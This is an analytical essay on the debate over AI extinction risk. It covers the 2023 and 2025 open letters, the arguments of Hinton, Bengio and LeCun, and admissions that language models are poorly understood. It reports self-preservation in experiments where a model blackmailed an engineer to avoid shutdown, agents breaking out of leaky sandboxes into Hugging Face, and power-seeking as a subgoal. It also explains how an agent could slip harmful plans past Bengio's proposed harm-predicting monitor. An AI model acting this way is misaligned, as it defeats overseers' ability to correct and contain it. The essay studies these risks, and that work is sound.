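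Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that Mitchell also thought it unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". She thought the letter's priorities suited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, to which the Musk Foundation was a major donor. The institute responded to the question of measurement by suggesting a limit on the computation used in a training run, since most researchers regard that as a good proxy for power. This is a workable idea, but the letter named no limit, so its signers had not agreed on one.

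### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked the signers directly. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly all the early signatories from MIT, who they thought were more likely to answer. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails, and spoke to 21 signatories in person. People too busy for a half-hour interview could fill in one of two online forms. The contributors included retired academics, law professors and company heads. The interviewees approved how the paper represented them. The paper was coursework and had not been peer-reviewed.

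Almost none of these people had signed hoping for a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. A large majority did not share the letter's most apocalyptic fears.

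The signatories wanted somebody to pay attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter might make it easier for companies to be cautious, because a firm that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. Others wanted to push regulators to act. Baeza-Yates had objections to the letter but saw that the famous names at the top would give it public influence. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

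The interviewees worried mostly about the present or the near future. Most brought up job losses. Vardi expected phishing emails to become more convincing. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the treatment of the poorly paid workers who screen disturbing material for technology companies. Camilo Rojas, a researcher at MIT, worried about people growing attached to chatbots that companies present as personal coaches. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued by contrast that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build powerful AI.

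The letter and its signers differed less in subject matter than Struckman and Kupiec suggest. They describe a letter about existential risk signed by people with other concerns, but two of the letter's four questions are about propaganda and jobs. The signers disagreed much more clearly with the letter's main request, a six-month pause, which many of them thought was unrealistic and some thought was the wrong step. Everyone in the study agreed that AI development was moving too fast and that the market could not be left to govern it.

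The study can't show how common each motive was among all the signatories. About three-quarters of the emails led to no contribution, and people with unusual reasons for signing may have been more eager to explain them. Most of the dated interviews were also in late April and early May, after a month of public attacks on the letter. By then, some signers may have wanted to distance themselves from its more dramatic passages. But Vardi's answer alone shows that a signature on a long letter doesn't imply agreement with its contents.

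### Twenty-two words about extinction

The Center for AI Safety avoided this problem by keeping its *Statement on AI Risk* to one sentence, which left little to disagree with. In it, the signers declare that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority "alongside" other dangers to whole societies, and they give pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

Anyone who signs this statement accepts that AI poses some real risk of extinction, that people can reduce that risk, and that the world should make doing so a priority. LeCun, who puts the risk at effectively zero, could not sincerely have signed it.

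The sentence gives no probability, though, and a signer's own estimate could be quite low. A one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills all eight billion people means an expected loss of eight million lives, somewhat more than the number of deaths that countries officially reported from Covid-19. Someone with that estimate could reasonably call the risk a global priority while being 99.9% confident that it will never happen. Someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not could sign the same sentence.

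The sentence also gives no date, so the danger could be five years away or eighty. Because it mentions only extinction, a researcher whose worst fear was a permanent loss of control would, strictly speaking, have had no reason to sign.

The phrase "risk of extinction from AI" also does not specify the cause. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that it suggests a rogue machine acting on its own, but that a "rogue human" using AI could do the same damage much sooner. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, saw the danger more broadly. Bova reports in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that Hendrycks spoke of "numerous pathways", including people using AI to make biological weapons.

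Andrew Barto, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, signed both 2023 texts. He told Struckman and Kupiec that a machine may pursue the goal it was given in ways its designers did not foresee, and that propagandists may use AI to manipulate politics. The 22-word statement does not show which of these worries, if either, led him to sign it.

The sentence also does not call for a policy. People could sign it whether they favoured a ban, a licensing system or more research, and Altman could sign it while continuing to build advanced models. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international agency for AI the week before, modelled on the one for atomic energy, and that he also supported licences for makers of the most advanced models.

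Readers quickly overstated the sentence. The word "alongside" puts AI on the same list as pandemics and nuclear war, but it does not mean that the dangers are equally large. Roose's report described the signers as putting AI "on a par" with the other two, and the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

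Hendrycks told Roose that he had kept the statement short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and the remedies. He said a long list of proposed interventions "dilutes the message". By leaving out details, the center gave researchers fewer reasons to refuse to sign, but the public could also learn less from the signatures about what researchers think.

He also described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private. He said many people in the AI community wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers". According to the preamble, the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the danger seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. Worried researchers may all stay silent because each expects the others to laugh, and a public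 list of names can end that silence by showing them how many share their concern.

The names show that some people within the field shared the worry. The signatories listed in the press release include Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and senior scientists behind AlphaGo and the GPT models. But the names cannot show that most researchers were worried in private. In *Existential Risk?*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who could not see how AI would cause extinction, cited the Stanford professor Chris Manning's opposite claim that a "quiet majority" was busy building useful software and did not share these fears. Hendrycks and Manning both made claims about people who had said nothing in public. The 350 signatures are compatible with either claim because the letter does not record who read it and declined to sign. An anonymous survey is a better way to decide between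 the two claims.

### Whether talk of extinction displaces present harms

After the May statement, Meredith Whittaker raised the complaint about present harms again. She is the president of the Signal Foundation, which supports the encrypted messaging app Signal, and had left Google in 2019 after organising employees against its military work. She told the news site Context that predictions of doom overshadow harms that researchers have been documenting for years, such as racial bias in facial recognition. She wanted the people most exposed to those harms to shape regulation, and feared that the industry would do so instead.

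Whittaker also questioned the good faith of the company heads who had signed. She told Fast Company that she would believe them "when they quit their jobs, unplug the data centers", and compared them to a president who publicly begs for someone to issue an executive order.

Hendrycks had answered the complaint about present harms in the press release, where he named misuse and misinformation as immediate risks and said that industry and governments "need to also" confront the threat to human existence. The institute had argued in March that the companies might like a pause but felt unable to fall behind their competitors. That explains why one company would not stop alone, but not why so few people at the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter, which asked all the laboratories to stop together. They may have thought a pause was a bad idea, in which case competition was not the only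 obstacle. Whittaker's challenge also has little force against signers such as Bengio, who had no data centres to unplug. The further charge that such warnings are marketing is about sincerity and needs different evidence.

When the letters came out, nobody had tested the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a result they wanted. Participants saw news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, as a cause of immediate social harm, or as a benefit. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about present harms such as bias or misinformation.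 Participants were much more worried about these present harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. It is much weaker evidence about what Whittaker feared, because a person can add a new worry without dropping an old one, but a legislative committee with ten hours for AI has to divide them between worries. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also very different from reading them for years.

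The objection about institutions needs its own evidence, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into checkable steps. For example, critics of extinction talk have to show that it increases hype and investment, and then that the extra investment takes effort away from present harms. The paper doubts that extinction talk increases investment, because the success of ChatGPT could have produced both the investment and the fear. It accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could draw attention away from present harms, but questions whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent. A fair test would compare what legislators and funders did before and after spring 2023 with what they would otherwise have done, which is very hard to establish.

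### From a priority to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute released its next text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. It is also short, but it makes a definite demand. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

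The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the 2025 statement as building on the 2023 sentence, but signing one does not commit a person to the other. The 2025 preamble lists concerns including economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security, and ends with extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible could support the ban because they don't want machines to take over most human work, and someone who thinks it is quite likely could oppose the ban because they expect a less careful country to ignore it. Signing the statement therefore shows which policy a person prefers, but very little about how likely they think extinction is.

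The statement also leaves difficult practical questions open. No laboratory can be certain before training a model how capable it will be. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* reads the text as ruling out any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. That reading is sensible, but people could still disagree about what counts as substantial. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Respected researchers put the risk of catastrophe anywhere from near zero to near certainty, so a ban that stayed in place until they agreed could last a very long time.

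The signatories changed between 2023 and 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* listed among the signatories eight Nobel laureates, conservative and liberal politicians, and individual researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It named none of the heads of those companies, three of whom had signed in 2023. Their absence doesn't mean that they had stopped believing in the risk. When Altman warned of the dangers in early 2023, he also rejected a permanent halt, and a ban with no end date comes close to one. The company researchers who signed were publicly asking for a ban on something their employers were trying to build. In July 2026, laboratory employees published their own letter.

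## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which made today's language models possible. LeCun worked in Hinton's group in Toronto in the late 1980s, and Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs a few years later. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but LeCun did not. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. All three know how neural networks work, so expertise alone can't explain why they disagree about the danger.

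### Hinton's argument

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, after a decade there. He told The New York Times that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and added on Twitter that Google had acted very responsibly. Until then he had thought machines would take another 30 to 50 years, or longer, to become smarter than people. He changed his mind after comparing how brains and digital networks share what they learn.

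No two brains have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head. People have to pass on their knowledge in sentences, which Hinton estimates carry only about a hundred bits each. Copies of a digital network are identical, so a developer can run thousands of them at once, show each one different data, and average the resulting changes to their weights. Every copy then has what all of them learned, through an exchange of billions or trillions of numbers. Hinton had long assumed that making networks more like brains would improve them, but in early 2023 he began to suspect that digital networks already had the better way to learn.

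Hinton next argues that an agent has to set itself smaller goals to reach a distant one, just as a traveller to another continent must first get to an airport. More control over money, computers or people helps with nearly any goal, so he expects capable agents to seek control even if nobody has told them to.

He then asks whether people could stop such an agent, and finds very few cases of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. His usual example is a baby, which can control its mother because evolution made her care about its crying. *"The Father of Artificial Intelligence" Warns*, on the Israeli news site Srugim, reports that he told CNN a machine might one day be as far ahead of people as people are of chickens. He said it would be too late by then to ask how to stop it, so developers must make sure beforehand that it never wants to get rid of us. Hinton has lately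 found some hope in the idea of building systems that care about people.

The first step accurately describes how companies train large models, but it covers only training. Once a model is on sale, its weights normally stay fixed, so the many copies answering questions don't pool anything new. GPT-5 lost ten points in *A Definition of AGI* for this lack of memory. A company can still collect conversations and train its next model on them, which is a slower way to get the same advantage.

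The second step requires an agent with long-term goals, because a bank account would not help a program that only has to answer a chess question. The comparison with chickens also omits that developers have a lot of influence over what a model pursues, whereas chickens had none over what people want. Most of LeCun's reply to Hinton rests on this difference.

### Hinton's changing numbers

Hinton said in 2024 that he thinks the existential risk is "more than 50 percent", but explained that he usually gives 10% to 20% to allow for colleagues who are less worried. The "more than 50 percent" quote appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of well-known researchers' estimates on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that campaigns against building superintelligence. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human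 extinction within thirty years.

On 9 September 2026 the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. He answered that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. When the astonished presenter repeated this, he said "Yes". According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he also said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, and that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%.

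The last of Hinton's three figures (over 50%, then 10% to 20%, then 10%) covers a much shorter period, so the decline doesn't show that he was growing calmer. If the risk were the same in every decade, a 10% chance in ten years would become a 27% chance in thirty, well above the 10% to 20% he gave for thirty years in 2024.

The Chinese news site ifeng reports in *"AI Godfather" Hinton* (2026) that he also told *Newsnight* he used to expect such a catastrophe in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less. He has probably become more worried, but the 10% figure is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because it was someone else's and he only declined to call it unreasonable. He might have said the same if the presenter had asked about 20%.

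Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to all such percentages. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) quotes him as calling them a "gut vibe check" that misleads the public by looking like a measurement. Hinton said much the same about gut feelings on CNN. But if nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how Hinton knows that 1% is foolish. Perhaps he means that anyone who says 1% must be 99% sure that people can live safely alongside smarter machines, and that nothing in human experience justifies that confidence. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not make 10% a better guess than 3% or 30%.

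### Bengio's change of mind

At about the same time, Bengio changed his mind about how soon machines might become dangerous. He told the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank, that ChatGPT made him ask what would happen if the trend continued and what kind of world his children would live in. He already knew the arguments about dangerous machines. In a 2023 web forum comment, he wrote that he had been reading a few papers on AI safety for about a decade, but had only recently started to write about the subject.

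That year he asked people to convince him that he shouldn't worry, and said nobody had. He put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%, an estimate also recorded in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Bengio answered the sceptics at length in a July 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argued that intelligent machines need not be kind, because being good at reaching goals doesn't make the goals good. He also argued against trusting companies to build only well-behaved systems, because what is profitable for a company may not be safe for everyone else. Some sceptics compare worrying about AI to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous stake is supposed to outweigh even the tiniest probability. Bengio replied that the probabilities researchers give for an AI catastrophe are not tiny.

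In March 2026 he explained to a committee of Canada's House of Commons how he thinks training produces dangerous behaviour (Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026). He said that in pre-training, models learn to imitate people, who sometimes lie and who don't want to die. In later training, he said, they learn to strategise and achieve goals, and almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that preserves itself and gains power. He mentioned experiments in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to shut it down.

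The second stage produces the subgoals that Hinton describes, but the first adds a separate cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. If models resist shutdown because they are copying people, developers might reduce the resistance by changing the text they imitate. That won't remove resistance that comes from pursuing goals.

Asked when machines would match human intelligence, Bengio told the committee that experts' estimates ranged from two or three years to as long as 10 to 20 years. He said trends on tests of reasoning and planning pointed to about five years. He also said that AI for medicine and science could bring great benefits without anyone building superintelligence.

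### An AI that does not act

Bengio proposes a system called Scientist AI, which he and his colleagues described in a 2025 paper. He founded the nonprofit LawZero to build it. The system would explain and predict without having goals of its own. One part would generate theories that might account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer.

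Such a system could also guard an ordinary agent. Before the agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action causes harm, and software would block the action if

P(harm, given the action) > a chosen limit.

Bengio told the committee that a system built to make honest predictions could not lie about the effects of what it was about to do. But an honest prediction can still be wrong. If a predictor used to screen an agent's plans wrongly passed one harmful plan in a thousand, an agent that tried 5,000 variations on a harmful plan would get about five through. The predictor would most need to be reliable on unfamiliar plans designed by something cleverer than the people who built it, but it would have the fewest similar examples to learn from in those cases.

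Bengio also describes a commercial problem. Companies want to automate jobs, which requires systems that act with little supervision. A machine that only answers questions would be less useful to them. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments agreed to give LawZero up to CAN$300 million, so at least it doesn't have to depend on those companies for money.

A week later Bengio told the United Nations Security Council that it faced an "unprecedented threat" from AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI's dangers 'real and imminent,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells UN* (2026). He was more measured in an interview that month in The Times of Israel's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*, where he called the destruction of humanity "an extreme" and said that even a shutdown of the banking system would be very serious.

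### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun's best-known technical argument starts from the way LLMs write. They produce one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on the ones before it. In lectures in 2023, LeCun supposed that every token has some probability e of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct would then be

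P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model had a one in a thousand chance of getting each token wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. LeCun said this flaw could not be fixed without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions fit current models badly. A model that writes out intermediate steps can correct its mistakes, so an early error need not make the final answer wrong. Models now often write many thousands of tokens before they reply. If the formula described them, they would nearly always fail unless e were extremely small.

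LeCun's other main argument is about data. According to Thoughtful Technologist's notes on a panel, he said that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text used to train an LLM. About 16,000 waking hours at about two million bytes a second gives 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which is consistent with his figure. Someone reading eight hours a day would need more than 400,000 years to read that much text. LeCun concludes that children learn how the world works from visual input that text can't replace.

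The byte count is weak support for this conclusion, because one moment of vision is usually almost identical to the next, and because children born blind acquire plenty of common sense with far less data. The uneven results of the last few years are better evidence for LeCun. Companies have built models that solve hard mathematics problems, but nobody has built a robot that can do the housework, even though clearing a table seems much easier to us than geometry.

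At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, LeCun named four abilities he considered essential to intelligence: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning. According to the forum's transcript, he said LLMs "are not capable of any of this". He expected a new kind of system to emerge within three to five years.

He was too sweeping about reasoning. According to The Decoder, Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind who argued against him on the panel, pointed out that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. Planning has also improved. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games even with the standard software, and a player can't do that well without planning several moves ahead. Persistent memory is still a weakness.

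None of this settles whether LLMs understand the physical world. The games have definite moves and simple pictures, whereas LeCun claims that methods which predict discrete symbols fail to predict continuous events, such as what happens when someone knocks over a glass.

His alternative is a "world model". In the design he favours, called V-JEPA, developers hide part of a video and train a network to predict an abstract description of the missing part rather than every pixel. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, but a useful model should predict that the tree will stay where it is. An agent with such a model could predict the results of several actions and choose the best.

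LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build these systems at AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman. The company has raised $1.03 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026).

LeCun's verdict on LLMs has varied a little since then. In January 2026 he called them a dead end in the pursuit of superintelligence, in an interview summarised in Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows* (2026). In June he allowed that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way", as the Observer reports. That is a noticeably weaker claim, since a slow path would still get there eventually. A month later he was again explaining why he considers them a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

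LeCun thinks machines can reach human-level intelligence, and he wants them to. Brown University (2026) quotes him as saying that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path towards it. Bengio reads the trends as pointing to human-level machines at about that time. Even if LeCun is right about language models, that only supports a later date. If AMI Labs succeeds, its systems will understand the physical world and plan, which would make them much more like the agents that worry Hinton. LeCun's confidence about safety therefore has to rest on something other than his view of language models.

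### The Munk Debate

LeCun and Bengio publicly debated the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in Toronto on 22 June 2023, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, joined Bengio in supporting it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell who criticised the pause letter), joined LeCun in opposing it.

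Von Wendt (2023), who sided with Bengio and says he is heavily biased, gives the fullest account of the arguments in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. In his summary, Tegmark and Bengio agreed on nearly everything, but their opponents disagreed with each other. LeCun accepted that people would eventually build superintelligence, but said they would make it docile. He compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Mitchell thought machines would stay below human level for a long time and called the fears ungrounded speculation. If she was right, there would be no superintelligence to control for many years, so someone could vote against the motion without accepting LeCun's argument.

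Von Wendt first recorded Bengio's probability of existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop where most of the researchers knew little or nothing about AI safety.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email. An early count was 61% to 39% in favour, and the final count was 64% to 36%. LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won because a Munk Debate goes to the side that gains support.

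Three points is a very small gain. Nobody has said how many people answered the email, but with 400 replies, chance alone could easily move the result by that much. The people who replied may also have differed from those who didn't. Munk Debates (2023) reposted a headline with a note that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points is the net change. If 20% of the audience had moved from yes to no and 17% from no to yes, the totals would have shifted by the same amount. The vote shows that the sceptics did not persuade most of a worried audience, but it shows very little about which side had the better arguments.

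### The premises on which they part

LeCun denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that people want power over others because they evolved as social animals, for whom status helped survival, and that machines have no such history. LeCun often adds that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest, and that many managers direct staff smarter than themselves.

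This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a clever machine would be ambitious like a politician. But it doesn't address Hinton's argument about subgoals, which doesn't assume the machine loves power. The comparison with managers is also less reassuring than it sounds, because clever employees need their salaries, obey the same laws as their managers, and are only slightly cleverer than them.

The blackmail experiments that Bengio cited give Hinton's argument some support. Sceptics can fairly reply that the experimenters built scenarios that gave the models few other ways to keep running. A model trained on many stories about machines resisting shutdown may also just be continuing the story. Its behaviour would then be a poor example of strategic power-seeking, but a model that acted out such a story with access to real computers could still do damage.

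LeCun also argues that engineers can give machines safe objectives. In what he calls objective-driven AI, a system predicts the outcome of each possible action and looks for the one that best completes its task within guardrails it cannot break. A kitchen robot might have a rule against swinging its arms near people while it holds a knife. LeCun expects engineers to improve such rules gradually, the way they made aircraft safe.

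Engineers can define a safe distance from a knife quite precisely, but a rule against manipulating people is much harder to write because advice, advertising and teaching all change what people think. A system could also break a rule by predicting an outcome wrongly. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes. That method works only if somebody survives the failures and can correct them, and Hinton doubts this would be possible with a machine much smarter than people.

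LeCun is closer to Bengio on this point than their public quarrel suggests. Both want a system that predicts the consequences of actions and blocks the unacceptable ones. LeCun would put the guardrails inside the agent, while Bengio would use a separate predictor with no goals of its own. Bengio's design has the advantage that the predictor isn't rewarded when the agent succeeds. But both designs depend on accurate predictions and on people being able to state what they want to prevent.

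They differ more over whether companies will take enough care. At the Munk Debate, LeCun argued that people would not build unsafe AI. Bengio, according to a commenter on von Wendt's account, recalled that oil companies knew about global warming and said that AI needs regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about it, because the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the sandboxes, the isolated environments for testing software, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". Bengio considers the ability of agents to act on their own like this the central threat.

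LeCun's diagnosis may well be right, and it partly supports his position, since better sandboxes are an ordinary engineering fix. But it also weakens his claim that developers will be careful. He told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, and he would have to trust these same companies with far more capable systems. An agent that breaks into another company while doing what its operators asked is also quite close to what Hinton fears.

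LeCun's remaining argument is that if criminals or terrorists use AI, the good side will have better AI. This may hold for software, where a defender with a better model can find and repair weaknesses before anyone attacks. It is less likely to hold for biology. A laboratory might design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of others while the disease spread.

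LeCun also criticises the people who issue the warnings. He told Forlini that many who work on AI safety have "an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He called Amodei "deluded", and said it was destructive to tell the public that AI might kill everyone. Even if he is right about effective altruism, that is no reason to reject Hinton's argument about subgoals.

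### Two predictions tested

Both sides have made forecasts that can now be checked. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more of them than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

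Software now matches specialists at some narrow tasks, such as spotting particular abnormalities on a scan. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes. Hinton treated reading scans as if it were the whole job, which is a reason to distrust his dates, particularly for anything that depends on institutions changing. He has also made the opposite mistake, since he used to expect general AI to take much longer than he does now.

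LeCun predicted on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that a model trained only on text, even one as powerful as a future "GPT-5000", would never learn that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He thought that no text in the world explained this. Within about a year, people were asking ChatGPT what would happen to the object and getting the right answer.

This failure damages LeCun's argument more than Hinton's prediction about radiologists damages his. Hinton's case for extinction risk doesn't depend on how quickly hospitals change, but LeCun's case against language models depends heavily on the claim that text can't teach a machine how objects behave. He underestimated how much physical knowledge writers unintentionally include in text. His broader forecast, that a new kind of system will take over, could still come true, since its deadline is 2028 at the earliest. The deadline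 for Bengio's estimate of human-level machines in about five years is later still.

LeCun's defenders can say that a correct sentence about a table doesn't prove that the model has any concept of tables. To check, someone would have to find out what the network computes to produce the sentence, and the companies that build these models admit that they often can't.

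## Admissions that nobody fully understands how language models work

Amodei wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers "do not understand how our own AI creations work". He thought outsiders were right to be alarmed, and called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Other company heads and researchers have made similar admissions, though they don't all mean the same thing.

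Amodei says that ordinary software does something because a programmer wrote code for it, as when a video game character says a line or a delivery app offers to add a tip. But when a language model summarises a financial document, he says, nobody knows precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it made a mistake when it is usually accurate. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who says these systems are "grown more than they are built", because developers set the conditions for training but don't decide the details of what develops.

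The contrast between ordinary software and language models is real but slightly overstated. Large programs often surprise the people who wrote them, but a programmer can usually trace a fault to a line of code that somebody wrote for a reason. A developer can follow a language model's calculation number by number without ever reaching such a line, because nobody chose the numbers. "Unprecedented" is also a bit strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, although it is harder to think of a machine whose makers knew so little about how it worked.

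Amodei traces many of the risks of AI to this ignorance. Developers who can't see what produces a model's behaviour can't predict when it will do something harmful, or rule it out. Asking the model doesn't help much, and he compares it to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. Developers also can't discover which tricks get past their filters against misuse except by trying them. The ignorance limits commercial use too, since lenders who must by law explain mortgage decisions can't leave them to a model that nobody can explain.

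Amodei also thinks that this ignorance of how models work has polarised the argument about extinction. In 2025 he wrote that nobody had found solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in truly real-world conditions. The case for extinction risk therefore rested on theory, which some people find compelling and others laughable, and he said he could sympathise with both. That is surprisingly mild for someone who has put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. He expected that any "smoking gun" would most likely come from looking inside a model.

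Amodei's remedy is a kind of MRI scan for AI, a check-up that would probably find a tendency to lie, a tendency to seek power, or a weakness that lets users get around the safeguards. Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei would "bet strongly" on having a reliable scan of even very advanced systems in five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, years before that scan. He asked for more researchers, laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips. He hoped the export controls would give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for this work.

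### Four meanings of "not understood"

People who say that nobody understands language models may be talking about how developers build them, what procedures the weights contain, what the next model will be able to do, or why a model gave a particular answer. Researchers know much more about some of these than others.

Developers know how they built their models because they choose the network's design, usually a version of the transformer, as well as the broad type of data and the training algorithm. Samuel Bowman, a computer scientist then at New York University and Anthropic, made the same point in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), a paper for policymakers and scholars outside the field. He explained that the designs of OpenAI's first three GPT models hardly differ. The third was far more capable mainly because of its scale, and OpenAI used roughly 20,000 times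 more computation to train it than to train the first. Outsiders may not know how newer models were built, because by 2023 developers had mostly stopped publishing how they trained them. Bengio and colleagues report that companies still limit what they say about training data.

Researchers know much less about the procedures that training leaves in the weights. They first looked for meaning in single units of a network. Amodei recounts that in networks that recognise images, they found units that respond to wheels, and a car unit that checks for wheels underneath. In language models, most single units respond to many unrelated words and ideas. The network represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept across many units, which researchers call superposition.

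Sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, can find combinations of a model's units that correspond to one concept. Researchers call these combinations features, and some are subtle, such as one for genres of music that express discontent. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most 3% of the total.

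Before training a larger model, developers can forecast how accurately it will predict text, but they can't tell from this forecast which skills it will have. OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-4 by extrapolating from small models that together took about 0.1% of the resources GPT-4 needed. Bowman wrote that a laboratory investing in a larger model is "buying a mystery box". Researchers apparently discovered only after training GPT-3 that it could learn a practical task from a handful of examples. They found only several months after its public release that it did better on hard problems when asked to write out its reasoning.

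Some sudden jumps in ability can be explained by how the test is scored. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives no credit for nine correct digits. If a model gets each digit right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass about 3% of the time. At 95% per digit, it will pass about 60% of the time. The score can jump even if the skill improves gradually. A developer could have predicted the jump by tracking accuracy on single digits, but only if they knew in advance that this was the skill to track.

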